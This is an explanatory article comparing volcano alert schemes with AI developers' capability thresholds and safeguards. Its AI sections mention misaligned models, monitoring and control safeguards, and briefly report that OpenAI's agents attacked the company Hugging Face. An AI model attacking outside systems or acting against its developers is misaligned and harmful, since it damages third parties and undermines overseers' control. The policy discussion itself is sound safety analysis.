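# Volcano alert levels as a model for AI capability thresholds

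## What volcano alert levels and AI capability thresholds are

A volcano alert level is a number, word or colour that a volcano observatory assigns to a volcano to sum up its state. An AI capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says its AI model needs stronger safeguards. Observatories have used alert levels since the 1980s. AI developers began to publish thresholds in 2023 and have rewritten them several times since. Both schemes reduce many uncertain measurements to a few categories, which people who did not take the measurements have to act on. These people are mayors and airline dispatchers for volcanoes, and company executives and regulators for AI.

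### What observatories measure, and the USGS levels

Rising magma breaks rock, causing small earthquakes that seismometers detect. It also pushes the ground outward, which GPS receivers and tiltmeters detect, and releases gas that scientists can measure. Most active volcanoes do a little of this all the time, so observatory staff first have to learn what is normal for each volcano. Activity above that background is called unrest, and it may end in an eruption or die away.

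The United States has about 170 volcanoes that have been active in the past 10,000 years, and the United States Geological Survey (USGS) runs five volcano observatories. It uses four alert levels for people on the ground and a separate four-colour code for aircraft. The table gives the definitions from *U.S. Geological Survey’s Alert-Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006).

| Alert level | Meaning for people on the ground | Aviation colour | Meaning for aircraft |
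|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The volcano is in a "typical background, noneruptive state", or has returned to one from a higher level | Green | Same as Normal |
| Advisory | The volcano shows "signs of elevated unrest above known background level"; on the way down, activity has decreased significantly but scientists still watch closely for a renewed increase | Yellow | Same as Advisory |
| Watch | "Heightened or escalating unrest with increased potential of eruption, timeframe uncertain"; or else an eruption is under way but "poses limited hazards" | Orange | Same unrest as Watch; or else an eruption is under way with little or no ash |
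| Warning | "Hazardous eruption is imminent, underway, or suspected" | Red | An eruption is imminent and likely to put significant ash into the atmosphere, or such an eruption is under way or suspected |

USGS does not assign the level Normal to a volcano that looks quiet but has no instruments on the ground, because nobody can confirm that unrest is absent. A volcano's background activity can also change. Scientists may at first treat extra steaming or a run of earthquakes as anomalous, then accept it as the volcano's ordinary behaviour if it persists.

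The ground levels and the colours usually change together, Advisory with yellow and Watch with orange. They diverge when the danger on the ground differs from the danger in the air. A lava flow that threatens a town but makes no significant ash might warrant Warning and orange, while a huge ash cloud that drifts over empty land might warrant Watch and red. There are two scales because a single one would misrepresent the danger to either people on the ground or aircraft.

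Observatory scientists choose the level based on monitoring data and what they know of the volcano's likely behaviour. They then notify federal and state emergency agencies, which pass the information on, and officials decide what to do. USGS does not expect anyone to choose a course of action from the alert level alone. With each change of level, the observatory issues a notice describing what is happening, which hazards are likely and how the episode might develop, and it updates the notice frequently.

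### How the schemes arose

Organised volcano watching is much older than alert levels. After Kelut erupted in 1919, the authorities in what is now Indonesia set up a Volcano Watching Service, and from 1934 it had observation posts at another volcano, Merapi. Formal alert levels were developed in response to the volcanic crises of the 1980s and early 1990s.

Mount St Helens, in Washington State, was the most influential of them. When it became active in 1980, it already had a warning scheme modeled on one from the National Weather Service. According to Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, that scheme did not capture rapid changes within the eruption. USGS scientists instead issued written factual statements about current conditions and advisories that looked several weeks ahead.

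Between 1980 and 1986, as the volcano built a lava dome, the new Cascades Volcano Observatory gave accurate warnings for 19 of 21 explosions, some as much as three weeks in advance. *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018) traces the observatory's decision to develop an alert scheme to the confidence this success created. It was a favourable case, because the activity ran in cycles and the scientists could learn the pattern. Winson and colleagues judged that only 19 percent of 194 eruptions worldwide between 1990 and 2013 had a suitably raised alert level when they began.

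In 1985 the United Nations Disaster Relief Organisation published *Volcanic Emergency Management*, a report containing one of the first alert schemes in print, called "stages of alert of volcanic eruption". Each stage listed signs of an approaching eruption, the approximate time until it occurred and a recommended response for disaster managers. According to Fearnley and Beaven, every scheme since has kept the same structure, a single scale whose levels rise with the perceived danger.

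The aviation colour code came out of an eruption of Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska. On 15 December 1989 a Boeing 747 flew into the volcano's ash and lost power in all four engines. It glided down 4 km before the crew restarted them, only 1 km above the nearby peaks. The Alaska Volcano Observatory began using the code in February 1990, while the eruption was still going on. In an email from that year, which Fearnley and Beaven quote, the observatory's scientist in charge recalled presenting the idea to a staff meeting of perhaps 30 specialists, who expanded it into a six-by-six matrix so that every discipline had its place. After the meeting the scheme went back to four colours. A Russian monitoring team in Kamchatka took up the code in 1993, and the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted it in 2005.

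As unrest escalated at Pinatubo, in the Philippines, before a major eruption in 1991, scientists there drew up a five-level alert scheme to simplify communication with local officials. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology later extended the scheme to Mayon, Taal, Kanlaon and Bulusan but wrote separate criteria for each volcano, so the same alert level can be based on different evidence at Taal and at Mayon.

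In 2006 the USGS replaced three schemes with the one in the table, and in 2014 New Zealand merged its two schemes into one. Winson and colleagues compared schemes from 11 countries and found that they use the same few elements: the signs observed, a one-line status, a recommended action, a time scale, and a number or colour. Few schemes include all of these. For example, the American and New Zealand levels don't include instructions to the public, whereas Japan's specify danger areas and the extent of evacuation.

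There is no international alert-level scheme for volcanic hazards on the ground. The World Organisation of Volcano Observatories attributes this to differences in volcanoes, monitoring, and the needs of populations, including their languages and the meanings they attach to colours. Aviation does have an international scheme, because a pilot may fly over volcanoes in several countries on one flight and needs the alerts to mean the same thing everywhere.

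### Evaluations, thresholds and safeguards

The most capable AI models can help both pharmacists and poisoners. Several companies that build these models have therefore written policies that set out which abilities would be dangerous, how the companies will look for them and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the clearest definitions.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, run to decide whether it has reached a threshold. To find out whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, OpenAI tests the help it can give at five stages: coming up with the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it, formulating it and releasing it. The questions include how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. The testers also check whether the model can use tools directly, for instance to order materials online.

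The result depends heavily on how hard testers try to draw out the model's abilities, an effort called elicitation. OpenAI says that it uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks). Even so, it treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may later prove able to do. A volcanologist with too few seismometers has a similar difficulty, but AI evaluators must also allow for elicitation methods improving after a model is released.

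A capability threshold is a concrete description of something a model could do, or help a person do, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model meets OpenAI's lower biological threshold if it gives a "novice" with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because if the comparison were always with last year's tools, each model might look like a small step while the baseline crept upward, much as background activity can at a restless volcano.

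Safeguards are the measures that a threshold requires. Against malicious users, a developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or limit access to people it trusts. OpenAI plans separately for a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions and could cause the harm itself. Safeguards against this include human and automated oversight and tight restrictions on what the model can access. Other safeguards, called security controls, protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft.

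### What the companies call their tiers

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, and applies them in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes High capability as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI dropped two lower levels, "low" and "medium", in April 2025 because they played no part in how it ran the process. Volcano observatories have kept their lowest level, which is useful because people living nearby want to know when they can stop worrying.

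The two names were still in use in the autumn of 2026, although OpenAI had promised in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to "evolve" the framework. On 1 September, Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

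Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are grades of protection, though newcomers often take them for grades of capability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures. Capability thresholds are separate, and reaching one triggers a move to a higher standard. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, the October 2024 version required ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for higher-risk abilities, such as autonomous AI research or help with weapons of mass destruction.

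The levels are no longer central to the policy. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February, and by July the policy had reached version 3.4. The main headings in the contents list of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are industry-wide recommendations, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, while the ASLs appear in the title of an appendix.

Anthropic still uses thresholds, and in November 2026 it applied one in an unusual way. The threshold concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November that declares the threshold met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though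 it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about where the company's research is heading and the second is about one model, so "threshold met" could refer to either.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them separately for each area of risk. It introduced the term in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. "Critical" is part of the general name for these thresholds, whereas OpenAI uses the word for the higher of its two tiers.

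Like an airline dispatcher before 1990, a regulator comparing the three companies has to work with several vocabularies and no common code. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for shared standards built on capability thresholds. It proposes perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis when used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity would be closer to a seismometer reading than anything in the current policies, but as a general measure of ability it would not show what a model could do with a virus or a power grid.

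### Who controls the hazard

When Anthropic introduced its levels in September 2023, it said it had modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, the tiers of containment for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A biosafety level prescribes how a laboratory must work with an organism it has chosen to keep, whereas a volcano alert level describes a natural hazard that nobody chose and nobody can stop.

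USGS can raise a volcano to Warning, and officials can then close roads and divert aircraft, but none of this affects the magma. An AI threshold, when it works, changes the hazard itself. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face and early signs suggested that Astra might be Critical. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI systems and the societies that govern them, and is not a fixed chance like a roll of dice.

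This control gives a developer an option that no observatory has, but it also creates a conflict of interest. USGS scientists classify the volcano and other agencies act, and none of them has a commercial interest in the volcano. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The company that declares the alert also bears the commercial consequences. OpenAI says that its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

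## Choosing what a level means

Whoever designs a volcano alert scheme has to decide what its levels mean. An observatory can use a level to describe what the volcano is doing now, forecast what it will do, rate the danger to people nearby, or tell those people how to act. These uses require different knowledge. A seismologist can tell from instruments that earthquake activity has risen above background, but whether to evacuate a valley also depends on its roads, its hospitals and how many people live there.

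### Activity, forecast, hazard or instruction

Alert levels mean different things in different countries. Fearnley and Beaven class New Zealand's levels as describing the phenomenon (what the volcano is doing), the American levels as describing the hazard, and those of Japan and Indonesia as concerned with the risk to people and the response to it.

New Zealand's scientists use six levels, from 0 to 5. Each covers the volcanic activity and the hazards most likely to accompany it (Das, Becker and colleagues, 2025, *The communication of volcano information in New Zealand*). Level 2, for example, is for heightened unrest with "potential for eruption hazards". The American level Watch has a similar meaning. Japan's levels combine the activity scientists expect with the danger areas and the extent of evacuation. Indonesia's levels outline how the volcano could affect nearby communities and help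 people there carry out the actions planned for each level. On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, the observatory assigns levels to zones, and a zone's level determines who may enter it.

The schemes don't fit these categories neatly. Watch combines a description of unrest with an undated forecast. It can also mean that an eruption is under way but is judged to pose "limited hazards". Fearnley and Beaven themselves note that American scientists decide the level from the volcano's current activity, so calling the scheme hazard-based is a matter of emphasis.

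New Zealand's emphasis on activity came out of a review described in *Challenges and Benefits of Standardising Early Warning Systems* (Potter, Scott and colleagues, 2017). Researchers interviewed scientists and users of the levels between 2010 and 2014, observed the system in use and analysed documents. They asked participants whether a level should be based on the activity, the hazard, the state of the magma underground, the risk to people, or some combination. Scientists preferred activity, which they knew most about and could judge faster and with less uncertainty. Users were more evenly divided, with a slight preference for a combination. One emergency manager wanted a description of the activity to understand the event and a description of the hazard to see what needed doing, because "people get twitchy about instructions given without context and justification". The final version describes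 the activity and lists the hazards beside it.

The New Zealand team left forecasts out of its level definitions almost entirely, because volcanologists there can forecast some volcanoes much better than others. If the definition of level 2 included "eruption expected within the next two weeks", scientists could not use it to report heightened unrest unless they also expected an eruption in that time. The team put forecasts for particular volcanoes in the bulletins that accompany each level.

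The volcanologist Papale, whose argument Fearnley and Beaven discuss, wants scientists, by contrast, to abandon alert levels altogether and give officials probabilities of eruption, which would leave all judgements about society to the officials. Fearnley and Beaven doubt that the two roles can be separated so cleanly. In 93 interviews at the five American observatories and among the people the observatories serve, they found that scientists thought of a level as a concise statement of the volcano's activity, while users took it as a measure of urgency. Officials might read a probability the same way, since they are busy and would still want to know how soon to worry.

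### Two meanings of Watch and orange

Watch and its aviation counterpart, orange, each cover both rising unrest and an eruption that poses little hazard. The designers presumably grouped these situations because both fall somewhere in the middle of a scale of danger. But someone who hears "orange" can't tell from that whether the volcano is erupting or whether conditions are getting worse.

Staff at both the Alaska and Hawaii observatories told Fearnley and Beaven about a commercial pilot who flew from Alaska to Hawaii while Kilauea was at code orange. In Alaska he had learned to associate orange with a restless volcano that might soon throw out ash, so he expected a diversion, or at least an ash advisory, when he reached Hawaiian airspace. He received neither and landed without trouble. He later found out that Kilauea was already erupting, with an ash plume so small that the authorities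 had prohibited only low-level flying close to the volcano.

The pilot had read the code correctly but relied on the wrong part of it. Under the international wording of orange, the observatory should specify the height of the ash plume where possible, and that figure would probably have answered his question if it had reached him. His mistake was harmless because he overestimated the danger, but a pilot used to Kilauea who encountered orange in Alaska could underestimate it.

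A Federal Aviation Administration official also worried that users could come to see Kilauea's level as normal, since the volcano erupted for years and its level stayed at Watch and orange. If it then erupted suddenly, a pilot who had stopped paying attention would put passengers in danger. An emergency manager in the Cascades compared this to the Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded terrorism alerts, which often stayed at one level for years and so lost their meaning.

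This evidence comes from interviews in which people described what they feared others would think, and the study didn't measure whether pilots had grown careless. Donovan and colleagues, whose work Fearnley and Beaven cite, ran an online survey about the Mexican volcano Popocatépetl from 2012 to 2014 and found that people perceived more risk when the alert level was higher. This suggests that the public notices changes, which supports using levels, but it doesn't settle what happens when a level stays the same for a decade.

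New Zealand's first alert scheme, from 1994, had a similar ambiguity. Some of its levels covered both unrest and eruptions, so when Ruapehu became restless later that year, people did not know which one applied. Scientists adopted a revised scheme in September 1995, one week before Ruapehu began a long series of eruptions. The new scheme used the lower levels for unrest and the higher ones for eruptions, as the current scheme does.

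A scale that ranks activity will sometimes misrank danger. A small eruption at White Island raises the alert level to 3, while severe unrest beneath a volcano near a city would stay at 2, although the unrest might be far more dangerous. A scale that ranks danger, like the American one, will sometimes group together quite different kinds of activity. The designer has to choose which of these mistakes users can more easily correct from the accompanying notice.

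### How many levels, and for whom

Officials at Popocatépetl use two alert scales. Emergency managers have seven levels, while the public has a "volcano traffic light" of green, yellow and red. The scales probably differ because officials have more decisions to make. Someone who must find buses and open shelters can use a distinction between early and late preparation, but a family in a village mostly needs to know whether to carry on, get ready or leave.

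If the two scales move together, at least one colour must cover three or more official levels. Officials can then step up their preparations without changing the public colour. This avoids needless alarm, but the traffic light doesn't show every change that officials know about. Villagers who find this out may wonder what else the colour leaves out.

More levels also mean more changes to explain. Metzger and colleagues studied a 1998 yellow alert at Guagua Pichincha, a volcano next to Quito. In Fearnley and Beaven's summary, Metzger's team concluded that alert schemes are hard to understand because each stage affects the society that hears about it and because the stages keep changing.

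The four ground levels cover eruptions and unrest, but some dangers near a volcano arise without either. Several American observatories run separate alerts for particular hazards instead of adding levels to the main scale. These include alerts for volcanic gas in Hawaii, lahars (mudflows of volcanic debris) in the Cascades and hydrothermal activity at Yellowstone. An Alaskan scientist told Fearnley and Beaven that nobody can project "a ten-dimensional problem down to one dimension" and keep its complexity. Separate scales keep some of that complexity if users can remember which scale is which.

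### One scheme or many

The USGS set four requirements for the national scheme that replaced its locally developed ones in 2006:

1. It had to accommodate volcanic activity of various sizes, styles and durations.
2. It had to work equally well while activity was rising and while it was falling.
3. It had to be equally useful to people on the ground and in aviation.
4. It had to retain and improve the notification procedures that already worked.

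Fearnley and Beaven point out that most of these requirements concern whether people can use the scheme, and few concern the science. Normal and Advisory have extra wording for a volcano that is calming down because the levels must work in both directions. Watch has a double meaning partly because the levels must cover every style of activity, so the same four have to serve both an Alaskan volcano that explodes and a Hawaiian one that leaks lava for years.

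The pressure for a single scheme had several sources. International aviation was adopting Alaska's colour code, and the United States was reorganising its emergency management after the attacks of September 2001. State officials wanted consistent terms, and the USGS wanted its own message to be clearer. None of these reasons depends on volcanoes behaving alike. Potter and colleagues argue that social, political and economic factors typically drive standardisation more than any region's scientific needs do.

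They nevertheless chose a single scheme for New Zealand. From 1995 the country had used one set of levels for frequently active volcanoes and another for "reawakening" ones, to make clear that unrest at a long-dormant volcano, such as a large caldera, might well not lead to an eruption. The reawakening set therefore had two levels of unrest and three of eruption, while the frequently active set had one of unrest and four of eruption. So level 2 meant unrest at a reawakening volcano but an eruption at a frequently active one.

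Participants in the review found this needlessly complicated. Nobody had defined whether a volcano's group depended on the time since its last eruption or on how often it erupted. A volcano could also change groups as it became more active, as happened when Raoul Island erupted in 2006.

Potter and colleagues considered grouping volcanoes by type, likely eruption size, tectonic setting, typical risk or region. They also considered a separate scheme for each volcano, which would have suited local conditions best but required at least 15 schemes. The case for a single scheme is that New Zealand has one volcano observatory and largely the same officials respond to every volcano, so they would have had to remember all 15. Potter and colleagues concede that separate schemes might cause less trouble in a larger country where each group of officials deals only with its own familiar volcano.

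The team asked participants to rank five drafts and revised the scheme several more times before it came into use on 1 July 2014. In one place in the common scheme, the writers chose "vent" over "crater" because some New Zealand craters are enormous and an eruption may break out on a volcano's flank. Scientists also drafted a guide with examples of "minor", "moderate" and "major" eruptions so that colleagues voting on a level would use the words the same way.

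Potter and colleagues report that the scheme has worked satisfactorily, citing unrest at Ngauruhoe, small eruptions at White Island and a return to level 0 at Te Maari. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they designed the scheme and the episodes were minor.

More generally, they argue that a common scheme is simpler to teach and can make warnings more credible. People who trust a source spend less time looking for confirmation and act sooner. But a common scheme leaves out local details that decisions depend on, so they advise users to decide in advance what information matters for each decision and not to base their responses only on a change of level.

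Aviation has a worldwide code because flights cross borders and because its problem is much narrower. Airlines face one main hazard, ash, and make similar decisions about it everywhere, such as whether to change route or carry extra fuel. Even so, Potter and colleagues report that the code has caused problems for low-level domestic and private flights.

In *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, the World Organisation of Volcano Observatories cautions organisations against posting global alerts that do not come from the responsible observatories, whose staff know the volcanoes and can best judge the data.

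The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii has tried something in between. It used to issue Warning and Watch levels for many Pacific countries. It now sends them all forecasts of, for example, wave height, and each country uses these to set its own alert levels.

AI is more like aviation than like villages, because a company may offer the same model in most of the world and a harm that begins in one country can end in another. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would have developers use a common measure, such as perplexity, and set the same limits on it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) also reports the commercial reason, which is that a cautious developer would not lose ground to its rivals if they all followed the same limits.

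### What an AI tier names

To share limits, developers would have to agree on what a tier stands for. It could stand for something the model can do, a set of safeguards, or the risk that remains after those safeguards. These correspond roughly to the hazard, the instruction and the risk in volcano schemes.

OpenAI defines its High and Critical levels by what a model can do, and attaches a commitment to each. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical one. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a separate Safeguards Report covers the design and strength of the protections. The Safety Advisory Group reads both and judges the remaining risk before it makes its recommendation. The level is therefore only one input to the decision, much as a volcano's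 alert level is only one part of the notice issued with it.

An outsider can't tell from a tier's name which safeguards apply. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High in the 2025 framework triggers security controls in all three risk areas. For biological and chemical weapons and for cybersecurity, it also triggers safeguards against misuse when OpenAI releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it probably also triggers safeguards against a misaligned model when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. When the post was written, OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical, a level one of its models reached a little over a year later.

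When OpenAI dropped Low and Medium, it kept the two thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments". That makes sense if a level exists only to trigger an action, but volcano alert levels have other uses. The people Fearnley and Beaven interviewed mostly valued a change of level as a signal to pay attention and read the accompanying notice. No USGS level requires anyone to do anything, yet a user at the National Weather Service said the levels drove its staffing.

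Advisory distinguishes a restless volcano from a quiet one, and Medium could have done the same for models approaching High. Without Medium, a model just short of High and a model nowhere near it have the same status. OpenAI publishes its findings with each major release, so a patient reader can find the difference in the report, but a mayor or a minister is less likely to read it.

Because Anthropic defines capability thresholds separately from AI Safety Levels, it can raise its protections without claiming that a model is dangerous, and revise a threshold without rewriting the safeguards. The drawback is that newcomers misread the level numbers, just as the Alaskan pilot thought orange described what Kilauea might do next.

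Specialists do not agree on the vocabulary for thresholds. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) defined a capability threshold for their respondents as a combination of model capabilities and adequate safeguards, but acknowledged that others use the term for the capabilities alone and treat safeguards as the response. They reserved "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, used "risk thresholds" for limits that it had defined by capability.

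Another weakness of defining tiers by ability is that a developer's leading models may stay in the same tier for a long time, as Kilauea stayed at orange. Better safeguards don't reduce a model's abilities, and new models are usually more capable than old ones, so OpenAI's leading models will probably all be Critical in cybersecurity from now on. The framework has no higher level to mark further increases in ability.

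OpenAI's recent statements put more weight on remaining risk. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release, and needs a safety review to advance. At each stage, OpenAI's staff judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. A model could therefore be acceptable in a sealed research environment and unacceptable on a customer's computer, even though its tier would be Critical in both places.

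OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits in November. According to Anews, the first threshold should concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Such a limit would depend on the developers as much as on the model, and it could move upward as monitoring improved. Volcano alert levels have no equivalent, because better seismometers don't make a volcano less hazardous.

### Deriving capability thresholds from risk

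All these tiers leave open why a threshold should sit at one level of ability and not another. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that developers should work backwards from how much harm society will accept. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model might be allowed to raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a given number of percentage points.

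Other industries already use such limits. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely may happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that ability is only a proxy for risk. The danger from a model that can help design a toxin also depends on how many people want to use a toxin, whether they can access the model, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and gave little attention to how likely that was. A capability threshold set this way can be too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

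Defining levels by risk also gives different dangers a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, so a company could set its thresholds for biology and cyberattacks at the same level of expected harm. If it sets them separately, a model at the biological threshold may pose far more risk than one at the cyber threshold, and the company will spend its safety budget in the wrong places. New Zealand's old level 2 was similarly inconsistent, meaning one thing at Ruapehu and another at a reawakening volcano. A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for executives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they have found is acceptable.

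Koessler and colleagues set out how a developer could get from a risk threshold to a capability threshold:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable, for example how large an increase in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills many people.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the steps from an ability to a harm: a terrorist group gets access to the model, plans a weapon with its help, develops the weapon and uses it.
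3. Estimate how able the model would have to be for the risk to pass the limit if nobody added safeguards. That ability becomes the capability threshold.
4. Choose safeguards that would bring the estimated risk back below the limit.

How high a risk limit should be depends on how much it covers. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. A company that set a separate limit for every route to a biological attack would have to keep each one low, or the total risk could exceed what anyone had meant to accept.

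The estimates are hard to make because AI has caused few serious incidents. Estimators must rely on models and expert judgement, which are least reliable for rare disasters. The necessary information is also divided between companies, which know what their systems can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. A company that needs a low estimate to release a model has a reason to produce one, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easier to defend. Somebody must also decide how much scientific progress would justify a given loss of life. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies already make this decision implicitly each time they release a model.

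They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Until risk estimates become more reliable, companies should use them to inform decisions but not to determine them. New Zealand's volcanologists reached much the same compromise when they kept forecasts out of the alert levels and put them in the bulletins. Both approaches tie the trigger to what specialists can judge with some confidence and use the less certain estimate as supporting information.

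The later survey by Schuett and colleagues found limited agreement on whether to base capability thresholds on risk thresholds. In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 invited experts took part, rating 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The statement proposing this approach averaged 0.70 among respondents outside the private sector and −0.08 among those in it. Only about a fifth of those who named their sector worked in the private one, so the private-sector average comes from few people. Schuett also co-wrote the proposal, so the survey is not an independent check, and the team concedes that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

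A public consultation alongside the survey drew 45 participants. One stated the main objection, that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

The experts did not agree on the number of tiers either. On average, they disagreed with having a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67), but a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with having more than two tiers. Several commented that the right number depends on context, as it does at Popocatépetl.

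They had much firmer views on who should choose. The claim that AI companies alone should set thresholds drew the strongest disagreement of all 98 statements, at −1.43, but leaving the matter to governments alone was also unpopular, at −0.42. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is acceptable.

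## Turning volcano observations into a level

Observatory staff have to judge which alert level fits a volcano at a given time. To do this, they count the earthquakes in the seismic record, compare that count with the volcano's history, and check it against measurements of ground movement and gas emissions.

### From instruments to a decision

Staff usually begin by counting each day's earthquakes and sorting them by type, because different processes produce different signals. Breaking rock makes short, sharp signals, while moving gas and fluid make either slower ones, called low-frequency earthquakes, or a continuous vibration called tremor.

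At a well-studied volcano, these signals fit into a sequence. Takagi and Yamasato's *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* describes the usual sequence at Asama in central Japan, where scientists have run an observatory since 1911. As magma refills a chamber about 5 km west of the volcano, the ground above swells and the surrounding rock breaks, often several months before an eruption. The magma in the chamber loses gas, so sulphur dioxide output rises. As magma climbs towards the crater, escaping gas sets off low-frequency earthquakes and tremor, and the crater begins to glow.

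Few volcanoes have such a well-documented pattern. Pallister, Papale and colleagues (2019), in *Volcano observatory best practices (VOBP) workshops*, report that scientists still interpret monitoring data largely by experience, although physics and statistics are improving forecasts. That experience is hard to get because a scientist at one observatory may go through only a few real crises in a career.

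At the American observatories, scientists first try to agree on what the volcano is doing, then on what it may do next. The scientist in charge decides whether to change the level, usually by consensus of the staff. They then telephone the key agencies in an order set for that area, so that officials can ask about the reasons, and email the notice afterwards. A senior scientist at the Cascades observatory told Fearnley and Beaven that understanding a volcano is "part science, partly an art". A colleague in Hawaii complained that the scheme "forces the scientist to think about the alert levels rather than the science".

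Who sets the alert level varies by country. In Japan, monitoring officials at the Japan Meteorological Agency choose the level using written criteria for each volcano. In Italy, the national Department of Civil Protection makes the formal decision after scientists advise it.

### The criteria for one volcano

Ontake, a 3,067-metre volcano in central Japan, shows how much written criteria can do. Its four recorded eruptions, in 1979, 1991, 2007 and 2014, were all small and phreatic, meaning driven by steam. Such eruptions often come with little warning.

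The Japan Meteorological Agency's *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準とその解説* (2025) gives the current criteria and the reasons for them. Staff must raise Ontake from Level 1 to Level 2, which restricts access to the area around the crater, if they observe any one of the signs below. The first two columns paraphrase the agency's wording, and the third is an assessment of what it leaves open.

| Sign | What is enough for Level 2 | What staff still have to judge |
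|---|---|---|
| Eruption | A very small eruption that drops ash around the crater, or a larger one that throws big rocks or sends hot flows up to 1 km | Very little, if they can see the summit |
| Earthquakes | At least 50 in 24 hours, or at least 100 in 10 days | Which signals are volcanic earthquakes |
| Tremor | At least 6 episodes in 24 hours, or one episode that lasts 5 minutes or reaches 10 micrometres per second | Which signals are tremor |
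| Steam and gas | An increase in the plume or in gas output | How large an increase, and over how long |
| Two weak signs together | Earthquakes or tremor increase but stay below the figures above, while the ground shows slight swelling | What counts as an increase, and whether the swelling is real |

The agency chose 50 earthquakes a day because activity reached that figure before the eruptions of 1991, 2007 and 2014. It knows of only two increases that met the criteria but seem unconnected with an eruption, and each lasted a few days at most. The next eruption will test the rule better than those three, which the agency used to justify it.

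There is less evidence for the other signs. The tremor figures come from the 1991 and 2007 eruptions. The agency includes increases in steam or gas because they have occurred at other volcanoes, though nobody has seen them before an eruption of Ontake. It does not treat slight swelling as sufficient unless earthquakes or tremor also increase.

The criteria for the higher levels contain almost no numbers. Level 3 requires, for instance, tremor that is stronger or longer than at Level 2, or "clear" swelling. Level 4, at which older residents and others who need more time leave their homes, requires frequent large earthquakes or swelling on a scale never before observed. Ontake has had no magma eruption in recorded history, so the agency drew on other volcanoes, such as Asama. It lists numerical criteria for Levels 4 and 5 as work still to do. The criteria are therefore more exact for closing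 a summit than for evacuating a town, where a mistake in either direction would do far more harm.

Takagi, who works at the agency, and Yamasato write that officials raise and lower levels "strictly in accordance with these criteria". But the Ontake document's final clause lets officials make an overall judgement if they see changes never observed before or obtain new kinds of data. That seems sensible for a volcano with four recorded eruptions, but it means even these criteria leave officials some discretion.

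### Three ways to combine signals

A volcano rarely produces just one signal. Observatories can combine several signals by setting numerical triggers in advance, asking experts to weigh the evidence together, or calculating a probability.

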